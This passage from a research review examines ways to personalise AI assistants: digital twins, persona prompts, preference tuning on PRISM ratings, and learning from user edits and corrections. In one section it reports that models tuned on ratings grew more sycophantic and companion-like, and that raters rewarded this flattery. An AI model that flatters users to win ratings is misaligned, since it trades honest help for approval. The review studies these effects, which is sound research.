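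In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison by inviting people from the same panel to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation, and putting the same questions to their twins. They measured accuracy as closeness on the answer scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Twins given a person's full survey history averaged 0.748, those given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, and those given no personal information averaged 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629.

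The full history did help tell people apart. The correlation between twins' and people's answers rose from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197 with the full history. Peng and colleagues explain how the correlation can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both. Fuller twins might answer 3 and 5, which gets the order right but is still off by one point for each person. The right order may be enough for a pollster, but an assistant that serves one person has nobody to rank her against and needs to know how long her answer should be.

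Even the improvement in correlation was small in absolute terms. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that demographic twins account for about 2.2% of the variation that remains after removing each question's average answer, and full twins for 4.4%. Replacing the model with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the figure for full twins, as did fine-tuning.

Rich descriptions gained 12 points in one project and almost nothing in the other, most likely because the second project's questions had less to do with its descriptions. Park and colleagues predicted GSS answers from other GSS answers and from an interview about people's lives and opinions. In the second project, more than half of a twin's history was personality questions, and the new studies asked about very different matters. The failure on the money games in Park and colleagues' own data also fits this explanation. Scoring may have contributed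 too, since one project counted exact matches and the other measured distance, as may the second project's stronger demographic baseline, which used 14 facts compared with five. The choice of model doesn't explain the gap, because interviews still beat demographics by more than nine points when Park and colleagues used the much older GPT-4o.

Other work also suggests that relevance matters more than volume. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced the full survey transcript with a shorter profile learned for one task, predicting people's responses to product prices. Exact accuracy rose from 57.3% to 62.3% in one wave of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli et al., 2026) studied demographic groups rather than individuals. Profiles built from people's film reviews or shopping histories seldom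 improved predictions of survey answers, while those built from answers to the same survey got better as the number of answers grew.

### From survey answers to judging a reply

None of these experiments had people choose which of two assistant replies they preferred. Someone answering a GSS question about the death penalty may be reporting an opinion they have held for years, whereas a choice between two replies depends heavily on text the person has never seen before.

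The closest evidence comes from people who rate texts. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten datasets in which people had judged whether messages were, for example, toxic, polite or ironic. They used regression to separate variation due to the text from variation due to recorded facts about the rater, mostly demographics and sometimes attitudes or habits. These facts explained at most 10.6% of the variation in any dataset, while the texts explained up to about 70%. In a survey about the 2012 US presidential election, facts of the same kind explained 72% of the variation in how people voted.

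Hu and Collier also gave the facts to language models and found modest and uneven improvements. GPT-4 became better at predicting judgements of irony but slightly worse at predicting judgements of toxicity. The models are now old, but better ones can't change the regression figures, which don't involve a language model. The main obstacle was that the facts explained little of the variation in ratings of the texts. On survey questions where the facts did matter, the best model captured 81% of the variation that a regression trained on the real answers could explain.

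A regression on demographics doesn't measure what a two-hour interview would add, and Hu and Collier note that personality or life experience may account for some of the unexplained variation. The later twin studies give some reason to doubt that such detail would help much. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for questions that called for a positive or negative evaluation, as judging a reply does, but higher ones for questions about people's dealings with technology. Ryan and colleagues found that demographics predicted people's choices between real chatbot answers little better than guessing.

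The 72.8% for survey answers is therefore a poor guide to how well the same description would predict which reply a person prefers. It may be a better guide when the preference depends on a settled opinion, such as how to discuss abortion, than when the replies differ in tone or length. Interviewers could also make the description more relevant to the task by asking directly about assistants. Experiments with users are needed to find out how well demographic prompts work in a live assistant.

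### When a model fills in the gaps

If rich descriptions predict better than thin ones, a developer might ask a language model to expand a thin one. A model working only from the thin description can't add information about the person, even though the result reads like a real person. At best, the extra text helps the model use the information it already had, and at worst it makes guesses look like facts.

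Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested this with about a million generated profiles. They began with combinations of age, sex, race and state drawn from US census data. Language models added income and occupation, then political affiliation and leisure interests, and finally a free-form life story. At each stage, a model answered questions as if it were each person described, and the researchers compared the totals with real election results and opinion polls.

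The simulated election results moved further from the real ones as the models invented more of each profile. Profiles containing only census facts gave the closest results, while full life stories written by Llama 3.1 70B produced a Democratic win in every state in the 2024 simulation. Simulated people whose profiles had more invented detail also more often chose an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheap ordinary one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*, though Li and colleagues had no real answers to compare these with. The generated life stories also became more positive in tone as they grew longer.

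A model probably fills each gap with plausible or pleasant guesses that lean the same way for many people, then treats those guesses as facts about the person and leans further. Lee and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they had a model invent whole profiles for members of a demographic group. The simulated answers matched the group's real answers less well than when the prompt contained only the fact defining the group, such as an age range. This happened on four of five surveys by one measure and three of five by another.

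Both studies compared groups, so they don't show how often an invented detail is wrong for a given individual. But if an assistant expands "doctor, likes concise answers" into a paragraph about a busy clinician who dislikes reassurance, it becomes more confident in its assumptions about the user without any new evidence, which makes the biopsy report harder to get right. A system that expands profiles could limit the harm by marking which statements came from the user.

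### Which errors richer descriptions remove

More detail most directly reduces errors of omission, provided the detail bears on the question. It also reduces stereotyping. Park and colleagues checked whether each simulation agreed more often with the person's own answer or with the answer predicted from her demographics. Simulations based on the self-written paragraph matched the demographic prediction 75% of the time and the person only 60%. With the interview and survey answers, they matched the person 73% of the time and the demographic prediction 69%. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups also shrank, from 6.9 points with demographics to 2.7.

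The simulated people remained too uniform and too consistent. The spread of their answers was 70% of the real spread with demographics and 87% with the richest description. Their attitudes also followed their politics too closely. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.57 with demographics and 0.38 with the richest description, compared with 0.26 among the participants. If a user is liberal on most issues but conservative on one, the simulation will still tend to give the liberal answer on that one. With the richest description, repeated runs gave the same GSS answer 95% of the time, while people repeated their own answers 80% of the time.

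Asking people to say more about themselves may not correct their misstatements, because they can repeat the same mistaken account of what they do. A longer self-description also won't provide the missing context for a particular request unless the person happened to discuss that situation. For example, a doctor could talk for two hours about her career without mentioning how she would want to hear about her own biopsy.

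Longer descriptions also go out of date. Park and colleagues' main scores compare predictions with answers people gave in the same wave as the description. Accuracy with the richest description was 72.8% on those answers and 70.7% on answers from two weeks later. Few of the participants' opinions will have changed in two weeks, so most of that loss is probably noise, such as a mood or a habit of answering that affected both the description and the first set of answers. Over months, real changes of opinion add to the loss.

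## Experiments with people that compare descriptions and interactive feedback

To compare descriptions and interactive feedback fairly, researchers need real people who both supply the information and judge how well a system used it. Li, Tamkin and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). Some of their 388 participants wrote a description of what they wanted, while others answered a language model's questions about it.

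### Answering questions instead of writing a paragraph

Each participant worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid email addresses. One group had up to five minutes to write down their preferences in as much detail as they could. Other groups spent five minutes with GPT-4, which asked one group yes-or-no questions, asked another open questions, and gave a third invented borderline cases to judge. Everyone then judged a new set of articles, situations or strings, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from what each person had written or answered.

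GPT-4 asked clarifying questions and could base each one on the earlier answers. But the participants never saw its predictions, so they could not correct wrong ones.

GPT-4 gave each prediction as a probability. If it put the chance of a "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when she said no. Li and colleagues then subtracted the score GPT-4 got with no information about the person. They measured the resulting gain at the end, and also minute by minute to account for how early each method got useful information.

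Questions did better than the written paragraph in 6 of 10 comparisons on the final score and in 7 of 10 on the time-weighted score. These are the published counts, although three kinds of question on three subjects make nine comparisons. Yes-or-no questions were the most reliable, scoring higher than the paragraph on all three subjects. The groups had 19 to 31 people, which was too few to rule out chance in the result on the ethics of stealing bread.

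Participants also rated how mentally demanding the task was on a scale from 1 to 7. They generally found answering questions less demanding than writing, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example. Answering a few easy questions may therefore take less effort than writing a description.

For email addresses, GPT-4 did slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. This could be noise, but Li and colleagues also found people whose rules didn't match their judgements. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted "user@domain.edu". A system that followed the written rule would have confidently rejected that address. The participant had probably based the rule on familiar addresses, and an unfamiliar one showed that it was too narrow. A question about ".edu" would have shown this before the system made a mistake.

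The writers didn't realise how much they had left out. Those who wrote about articles rated their paragraph's coverage of their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 on average before they saw the test cases, and at 3.9 afterwards. Among those who wrote about stealing bread, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Asking people whether their profile is complete is therefore a poor way to find the gaps in it.

Answering questions might also change what people want, which would make them easier to predict even if the questions didn't reveal what they wanted beforehand. Li and colleagues saw no such effect when they compared the share of people who said yes to each test case after answering questions with the share who did after writing a paragraph. Their comparison could still have missed changes that went in opposite directions for different people.

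The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now far behind the best models, both asked the questions and made the predictions. A newer model would probably ask better questions, but it would also infer more from a paragraph, so the gap between the two methods could now be larger or smaller.

### Inviting the PRISM participants back

In 2023, participants from 75 countries in the PRISM project rated up to four answers to each opening message they wrote, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The answers came from 21 language models current at the time. Participants then continued the conversation with the model whose answer they had rated highest. Kirk and colleagues trained models on these ratings, and in 2025 invited the raters back to try the new models. The 530 who returned came from 52 countries.

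Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The **generic model** was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as its developer Meta had released it.
- The **pooled model** was the same model after further training on everyone's PRISM ratings.
- The **individual model** had the same further training, but it also learned a separate representation of each rater.
- The **prompted model** had no further training and instead received information about the participant in its prompt.

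Each participant tried one of four versions of the prompted model, chosen at random. Half of the participants got the 8B model and half got a 70B model from the same Llama family. For half of the participants, the prompt contained only their demographics. For the others, it also included their own statement of how an AI should behave and a profile that GPT-4o had written from their past conversations and ratings.

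Participants held four conversations, one each about a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each, they wrote an opening message, saw answers from four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them.

During the experiment, the models adapted further to the participant only by reading the conversation so far. The experiment therefore compares earlier feedback with written descriptions, and does not test how well a system would do if people could keep correcting it.

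### How the individual model learned from ratings

Kirk and colleagues trained the pooled model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that learns from pairs of answers. Suppose user u preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂ in reply to message x. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the original model writes answer y, and π(y | x, u) the probability that the model in training writes it for this user. The personalised version of the method calculates

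Δ(u) = log[π(y₁ | x, u) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − log[π(y₂ | x, u) / π₀(y₂ | x)].

Δ(u) is positive if training has moved the model towards the answer the user preferred and away from the one she rejected. The predicted probability that she prefers y₁ is σ(βΔ(u)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. Before training, Δ(u) is zero and the prediction is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of y₁ and halves that of y₂, then Δ(u) is log 4. With β = 0.5, as in this experiment, the prediction rises to two-thirds.

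Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over all the pairs:

−[α log σ(βΔ(u)) + (1 − α) log σ(βΔ(u₀))].

Here u₀ is a generic user who stands in for any unknown user. The term with u trains the model to predict a choice when it is told who made it, and the term with u₀ trains it to predict the same choice without that information. Kirk and colleagues set α to 0.5, which weights the two terms equally. The pooled model's objective has a single term of the same form, with no user in it.

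The model represents each user as a mixture of ten patterns that it learns from everyone's ratings. Users differ only in the ten weights that set their mixture. The resulting mixture goes before the user's message as ten "soft tokens", which are strings of numbers that the model processes as if they were words. Having only ten weights per user makes good use of a small number of ratings, but it represents people poorly if their tastes don't resemble any mixture of the shared patterns. This limit may be one reason why the individual model gained so little over the pooled one.

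### What participants preferred

| Model | Share of opening choices | Odds ratio | Odds ratio at equal length | Rating after the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.14 | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.02 | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.98 | −3.6 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that participants were more likely to choose the model's opening answer than the generic model's. The ratings are differences from the generic model's ratings on a 100-point scale.

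Participants clearly preferred both models trained on ratings, but the individual model's lead over the pooled one was small on every measure. Its lead was borderline statistically significant on opening choices and 1.5 points on ratings. Kirk and colleagues also fitted a model to the full rankings, from which they estimated that the individual model had a 51% chance of beating the pooled model and a 65% chance of beating the prompted one. Participants also said what they would pay for a weekly subscription, though no money changed hands. Compared with the generic model, they bid 43 cents more for the individual model, 33 cents more for the pooled one, and 22 cents less for the prompted one.

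Most of the benefit therefore came from learning what PRISM's raters liked in general. The results on emotional wellbeing also suggest this, because the tuned models' lead was about as large there as on other subjects, even though the 2023 conversations hadn't included it. The models had probably learned a style of answering that many people like, which carries over to new subjects more easily than a person's views on particular ones.

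### What else differed between the models

The prompted models differed from the tuned ones in more than the source of their information and where it was stored.

Model size had a larger effect on ratings than prompt type. Kirk and colleagues' regression, which separates the two effects, estimates that using the 70B model lowered ratings by 6 points. Having only demographics lowered them by 0.9 points, well within the range of chance. The average ratings differ by more, at 52 for demographic prompts and 59 for prompts with the summary, possibly because the two groups also had different sizes of model.

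Model size also accounts for much of the poor results of prompts in general. By a rough calculation from the same regressions, the prompted 8B models averaged about 58 points and the generic 8B model about 59, so most of the 3.6-point deficit comes from participants who had the 70B model. Kirk and colleagues' conclusion that adding user information to the prompt actively hurt is true of the average over the four versions, but it is only weakly supported when the comparison uses the same model.

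Participants also tended to choose longer answers, with each additional 100 characters multiplying the odds of choosing an answer by 1.57. All the models had instructions to answer in about 50 words, but opening answers averaged 262 characters for the prompted model, 306 for the generic model and 355 for the tuned models. At equal length, the prompted model's disadvantage disappears, as does almost all of the pooled model's advantage, while the individual model keeps a small lead.

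It isn't clear that a fair comparison should remove the effect of length, because some people want fuller answers, and a system that learns this from their ratings has learned a real preference. But with a limit of about 50 words, an extra sentence may contain the answer's only concrete suggestion, so it would matter much more than in a 500-word answer. The limit also left little room for answers to differ in structure or depth, which may be where individual tastes vary most.

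The individual model's lead over the pooled one is even less certain after full conversations. When conversation length was held equal, both models had 1.19 times the generic model's odds of being ranked first by a participant. This adjustment may remove some of the real difference between models, though, because people also talk longer with a model they like.

Another problem with comparing sources is that the profiles drew on the same ratings that trained the individual model, so comparing the two mainly tests how to store feedback.

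A published example suggests how much the profiles may have lost. A retired man had written that people achieve more when they work together. GPT-4o described him as someone who values "collaborative principles" and wants clear, factual, neutral and concise answers in a professional tone, a description that would fit many people. The instructions to GPT-4o also included a sample profile of a "mature male" who values "collaborative principles", clarity and factuality. Perhaps the sample was based on this man, but a model that imitates a sample can easily give other people the same traits, which makes the profile another source of stereotypes.

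Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't optimise their prompts and that prompting probably works better with stronger models. Their results give reason for caution about small models with short, generic profiles, but little evidence about what a leading assistant could do with a good profile.

### The traits that ratings rewarded

To find out what the tuned models had learned, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade every model's conversations on scales from 1 to 10. The tuned models scored 0.46 points higher than the generic and prompted models on specificity (concrete content that fits the user's situation), 0.50 higher on sycophancy, and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (the tendency to present itself as a companion). They were very slightly less opinionated.

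Participants' ratings rose with specificity, sycophancy and relationship-seeking, even when length was held constant. Each additional point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the differences between the models in each trait gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. If these associations are causal, specificity raised the tuned models' ratings more than flattery did, but flattery also helped.

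The individual model had the highest average on all three traits, so some of its small lead may come from doing more of what everyone rewards.

### Predicting which answer a person chose

Differences in length and writing ability matter less if the system only has to predict which of two existing answers a person preferred. Ryan and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on choices recorded in PRISM, so the preferences again came from real people. The recorded choices come without reasons, so in their method, SynthesizeMe, a model predicts which answer the person preferred in a past choice and explains its prediction. It discards the explanations that led to wrong predictions. It does this ten times on different subsets of the person's choices, keeps the explanations that best help it predict held-out choices, and writes a persona from them. It then adds the persona to its prompt and searches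 for the past choices that are most useful as examples.

The full comparison adds two smaller Llama models to the 70B results given earlier:

| Information about the person | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demographics | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Persona | 51.1% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 51.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and past choices | 51.5% | 53.3% | 57.0% |

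Each figure has a margin of about ±1.25 points. Which source gave better predictions depended on the model. Demographics worked best with the smallest model. With the largest, they were no better than having no personal information, while past choices added more than three points. Apparently, a small model can associate a group with a style of answer but can't work out what a set of past choices has in common. The 8B model did slightly better, at 55.2%, when it used instructions for writing personas that the 70B model had helped to optimise.

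The richer prompts in the experiment with returning participants summarised past choices but did not include the choices themselves, and it was the choices themselves that helped the 70B model here.

All the accuracies are low partly because Ryan and colleagues chose difficult cases. They included only people with at least five recorded choices, and only pairs of answers on which five automated judges strongly disagreed. These figures understate how often a system would choose correctly in ordinary use, which also includes pairs where nearly everyone prefers the same answer and the system needs no personal information.

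Ryan and colleagues found that on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each additional past choice, up to the 15 they tested. Five choices were enough to beat a model with no personal information. The method also worked with other models, including several from 2025, and improved on the same model without personal information in 12 of 14 tests. On PRISM, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 points. Those tests didn't include demographics, so they can't show whether newer models widen the gap between demographics and past choices.

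A model with no information about the individual did better still. Ryan and colleagues trained a reward model on PRISM participants' pooled choices, and it correctly predicted 61.7% to 64.3% of the test choices, depending on its size. Three earlier methods that learn a representation of each user reached 54% to 58%. Adding personas to the pooled model changed its accuracy by at most about one percentage point in either direction, which is within the margin of error.

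The comparison with the prompted models is uneven because the pooled model was trained on thousands of choices of the same kind and the prompted models were not. Even so, as with the returning participants' preferences, shared tastes account for most of what these methods can learn. Individual differences could still be large, but the median PRISM participant in this test supplied 22 pairs from only five conversations, based on noisy ratings. A few noisy choices per person can reveal a common taste when a system combines them across hundreds of people, but they are much weaker evidence about one person.

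### Old statements and acceptable sources

In 2023, participants wrote statements about how an AI should behave. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants their own statements, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences, even though the share of them who used a chatbot daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

It's easy to agree with one's own words, and 47% of participants did change something when invited to edit their statement, but the edits were mostly small. Of the 20 themes that Kirk and colleagues identified in the statements, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants to 50%.

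Many of the themes, such as honesty, accuracy, politeness and lack of bias, are things almost anyone would want, so a statement about them can stay true for years without helping a system choose between two polite and accurate answers. For statements this general, what they leave out seems a bigger problem than changes in preferences over time. The 92% also doesn't show that people's narrower preferences stayed the same, since the statements seldom covered them.

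Kirk and colleagues also asked participants how acceptable they found six sources of information, in terms of usefulness, control and comfort. Acceptability averaged 74.2 out of 100 for active sources, which people supply deliberately, and 52.5 for passive sources, which a system collects or infers.

| Source | Type | Approximate acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | Active | 76 |
| Ratings of answers | Active | 73 |
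| Full chat history | Passive | 64 |
| Demographics | Passive | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | Passive | 50 |
| Physical reactions, through a camera | Passive | 36 |

Much of the large gap comes from the camera and the psychological profiling, which few people welcomed. Ratings scored only about 12 points higher than demographics. Participants accepted a written description almost exactly as readily as feedback. They seem to care about whether they chose to give the information, and they can choose to give either kind. Chat history is an awkward case because it contains people's corrections but also everything else they said. Participants thought it was useful but felt that it gave them less control.

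### Simulated copies of the participants

Experiments like this are slow and expensive, so Kirk and colleagues tested whether simulated users could have replaced the participants. They gave GPT-4o each person's demographics, self-description and stated preferences, and told it to play that person. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations with the four models and ranked them. In another, it held its own conversations before ranking.

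The models' strengths estimated from the simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with their strengths among real participants. But there were only four models to rank, and two were clearly better than the others. When GPT-4o judged the real conversations, it also put the individual and pooled models in the wrong order, and that comparison matters most for personalisation.

GPT-4o did much worse at predicting individuals. It picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it read the real conversations and 32% when it held its own, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants ranked the individual model first about 31% of the time, so a program that always named that model would have done almost as well as GPT-4o did after its own conversations. The participants' own ratings, given only moments after the rankings, identified the model they had ranked first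 in 69% of cases, so some of these judgements were unsettled.

The order in which GPT-4o saw the conversations distorted its choices. After holding its own conversations, it ranked the model in first position best 45% of the time and the one in last position best 7% of the time. Real participants slightly preferred the last position. Shuffling the order, as Kirk and colleagues did, corrects the group averages, but any one simulated person's judgement may still depend more on position than on her assigned preferences.

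The simulated participants also tended to discuss familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income, and avoided sensitive subjects that real people raised, such as abortion. On scales from 1 to 10, GPT-5.4 rated simulated participants 3.4 for sycophancy towards the assistant and 2.3 for naturalness, compared with 1.2 and 7.3 for real participants. When a real person became more flattering, the tuned models usually became more sycophantic in reply, but when a simulated user did, they became less sycophantic.

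Simulated participants often repeated details from their profiles word for word, scoring 3.6 for this compared with 1.4 for real people. This may be the most important difference for research on corrections. A simulated user whose profile asks for concise answers may tell the assistant exactly that, so the assistant receives the written description through the conversation. A real user might only type "too long", or say nothing and leave.

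## Experiments in which simulated users correct a system

To study correction over time, researchers need a user who works with one system for dozens or hundreds of rounds and whose wishes they already know. Few people would agree to so many rounds, so most experiments use simulated users. A language model can edit 200 drafts in a row, and the researchers can check what the system learned because they wrote the preferences themselves. Researchers assigned the preferences in all the experiments below except one, in which half of the participants chose by their own taste.

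### Inferring a preference from an edit

People using a writing assistant often fix a draft themselves instead of explaining what is wrong with it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues used these edits as feedback in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024). They called the general approach PRELUDE and their algorithm for it CIPHER.

In one example, GPT-4 had no information about the user and summarized an article about Puerto Plata, a province of the Dominican Republic, in several paragraphs of prose. The user replaced them with a short list of bullet points giving the location, the capital, the founding date and a few later events. After an edit like this, CIPHER has GPT-4 write a preference that would explain the change, such as "concise and factual writing style, bullet-point formatting". CIPHER then stores that preference with a vector, a list of numbers that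 represents the article's content.

When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds up to five stored documents with the most similar vectors. It has GPT-4 merge the preferences stored with them into one and adds the result to the prompt for the new draft. If the user then changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the merged preference as correct for the new document. A real user might accept a poor draft because she is in a hurry, and CIPHER would then treat its own guess as confirmed.

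GPT-4 also played the user, with a preference that depended on the type of document. It wanted brief bullet points for Wikipedia articles, playful stories for young children for news articles, and questions and answers for film reviews. The experiments used five types of document to summarise and four types of notes to turn into emails, and CIPHER received no label for the type. The simulated user first checked whether a draft met the preference and edited it only if it didn't. Without this check, GPT-4 edited every draft, including those that already met the preference.

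Gao and colleagues measured the cost of an edit as the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the user would have to insert, delete or replace. Each task lasted 200 rounds, and dividing the published totals by 200 gives the average cost per document:

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| One preference inferred from the first five edits | 326 | 123 |
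| One preference inferred from all edits so far | 290 | 134 |
| Similar past edits placed in the prompt | 193 | 162 |
| CIPHER, with five similar documents | 165 | 50 |
| The assigned preference placed in the prompt | 33 | 9 |

CIPHER cut the cost by about a third for summaries and two-thirds for emails. A version that used different vectors reached 73% for emails.

The two methods that inferred a single preference for all documents overgeneralised from the edits. On summaries they did worse than a system that ignored the edits, because a preference that suits a news story for children makes the notes on a Wikipedia article worse. CIPHER reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. In round 19, its preference for a Wikipedia article still included a "narrative Q&A style", which was part of the preference for film reviews. In round 193, its preference for abstracts of scientific papers still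 included bullet points, although the assigned preference was for a tweet with emojis and didn't include them.

The most common failures came at the first step, where GPT-4 had to explain an edit. It often missed, for instance, that the user wanted the text to be brief or in the second person. For summaries, CIPHER's inferred preference was closer to the correct assigned preference than to any other only 48% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. For emails, the version that required the least editing did so 36% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A system can evidently save the user a good deal of editing without working out what she wants in each situation.

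Gao and colleagues also had three people edit 20 summaries, ten written with the preferences CIPHER inferred and ten with the assigned ones. The people had to enforce the assigned preferences, not their own. They changed about 21 tokens per summary for CIPHER and 10 for the assigned preferences, while GPT-4 averaged 165 and 33 over the main experiment. Both people and GPT-4 changed CIPHER's summaries more, but GPT-4 edited far more than people did. For example, it rewrote a report of a jewel robbery as a fairy tale beginning "Once upon a time", which few people would do by hand when they could ask for a fairy tale.

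### Three ways to learn from one edit

CIPHER stores what it learns as text and leaves the language model unchanged. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) instead used edits to adjust the model's weights. They point out that a single edit can serve as a demonstration, a comparison or a cost.

Suppose a user wants 200 words and gets 400. She cuts the draft to 300 and stops because that is good enough. A system that treats the edit as a demonstration learns to write the 300-word version, which is still too long. If it treats the edit as a comparison, it learns that 300 words are better than 400, but not how short the draft should be. If it treats the edit as a measure of effort, it learns only that this draft needed 100 words of cutting, and it has to work out from other drafts what would have needed less.

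Demonstrations therefore fail when users improve drafts only part of the way. Misra and colleagues measure this with γ, the smallest probability, for any draft, that an edit produces the best possible response. They prove that one round of editing leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ of the original distance between what the model writes and what it should write. A model that imitates the edits perfectly can keep that remaining distance however many edits it trains on. If γ is 0.2, up to 80% of the original distance could remain.

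Comparisons avoid this limit but depend on an assumption about how people edit. If an ideal system would write version B four times as often as version A, the user must be four times as likely to change A into B as to change B into A. The recorded pairs must also cover the kinds of answer the trained model might produce, or training may push it towards text that no user has judged.

Learning from costs works best when the original model already writes good answers fairly often and the amount of editing depends on simple features of the draft. One weakness with real users is that a bad draft nobody bothers to edit has a cost of zero. Misra and colleagues analysed the method only in theory because it was hard to implement.

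They tested the other two on the summary and email tasks from the CIPHER experiment. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and another language model, Qwen3 32B, simulated two kinds of user. The thorough editor applied every preference assigned to a type of document, while the partial editor applied a random selection each time. After training on one editor's changes, each model wrote 200 new texts for the thorough editor. The table shows the average amount of editing as a share of the draft's length, which can exceed 1 if the user adds a lot of text.

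| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one training run | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

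The results on summaries fit the theory well. Demonstrations from a thorough editor nearly halved the amount of editing needed, while those from a partial editor barely reduced it. Comparisons did better than demonstrations when the editor was partial, but with a thorough editor they left the model worse than it had been before training. This may be partly because models trained on comparisons tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to trim their output.

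Training on both signals at once gave by far the best summaries, but training on comparisons alone worked much better for emails from the partial editor. The last method in the table avoids picking one approach in advance by keeping all three trained models and, as the user works, increasingly choosing the one whose drafts have needed the least editing. It was always close to the best method, though never the best in any column. The largest shortfall from the best method was about 0.16 both for this method and for training on both signals, compared with 0.58 for demonstrations alone and 0.87 for comparisons alone.

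These results are hard to apply to one person because the models trained on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. Someone who edits 20 emails a day would need 500 days to edit 10,000, and her preferences might well change in the meantime. An assistant could pool edits from many people, but it would then learn mainly what they have in common. CIPHER is more practical for an individual because it can use a preference after a single edit.

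### Questions and corrections before and after a change

An edit always comes after the system has acted. Liang and colleagues give bounds on mistakes that cover both clarifying questions and corrections made after an action. They also ran experiments to find out what each contributes when preferences change.

In the household experiment, a robot served 40 simulated users and chose one of four actions for each request. Each user's profile contained general preferences and exceptions. Alex, for example, likes black coffee but wants herbal tea when drowsy. In the shopping experiment, an agent served 20 simulated users and either picked one of three products or bought nothing. A product was right only if every listed feature was acceptable, and many wrong products had only one unacceptable feature. GPT-4o controlled the agents and played the users, but a fixed program judged the purchases and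 named the unacceptable feature.

The experiments had four phases:

1. The agent started with an empty memory and went through each user's requests several times, with feedback.
2. It handled new requests from the same users, without feedback.
3. The researchers replaced every profile with a changed one, and the agent went through the first set of requests again, with feedback.
4. It handled new requests from the changed users, without feedback.

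The table shows the percentage of requests that each agent handled correctly in the two phases without feedback.

| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

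In the household experiment, the agent that could only ask questions fell from 54.1% to 35.7% after the users' preferences changed, scoring below the agent with no memory. The agent with no memory improved, probably because the new preferences were easier to guess. Liang and colleagues had deliberately given the original users unusual tastes and then inverted them. After the change, for example, Alex wants an energy drink when drowsy, which a model might well guess without knowing him. The agent that could only ask questions still had notes on the old preferences.

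The agent could have asked about the changes in the third phase, but it rarely did because, like Kate's robot, it asked only when its memory held no answer. In one published example, it has a note that a user, Avery, likes herbal tea, so it still brings her tea after she has switched to coffee. It can't receive corrections, so it has no way to find out that she switched. Each note is a short text stored with a search vector. The agent's instructions don't tell it to consider how old a note is, so a note that was right in the first phase looks just as reliable in the third.

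In the shopping experiment, the same kind of agent rose from 34.4% to 56.0%. But all three agents with memory improved by 22 to 29 points, so the second test seems to have been easier for them, and the rise isn't good evidence that asking questions helps an agent cope with change. The agent that could only ask fell further behind the agent with both kinds of feedback, from 7 points to 14.

Questions added little to the final scores of agents that also received corrections. In the household experiment they added 2.6 points before the change and 0.5 after it, which is hardly more than the margin of error, and in the shopping experiment they added 2 to 3 points. They helped more at the start of the first phase, when agents that could ask questions avoided many of the mistakes that other agents had to make before learning anything. Answering a question may be worthwhile for a user if it prevents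 a wrong purchase, even if the agent would eventually have learned the same thing from the mistake.

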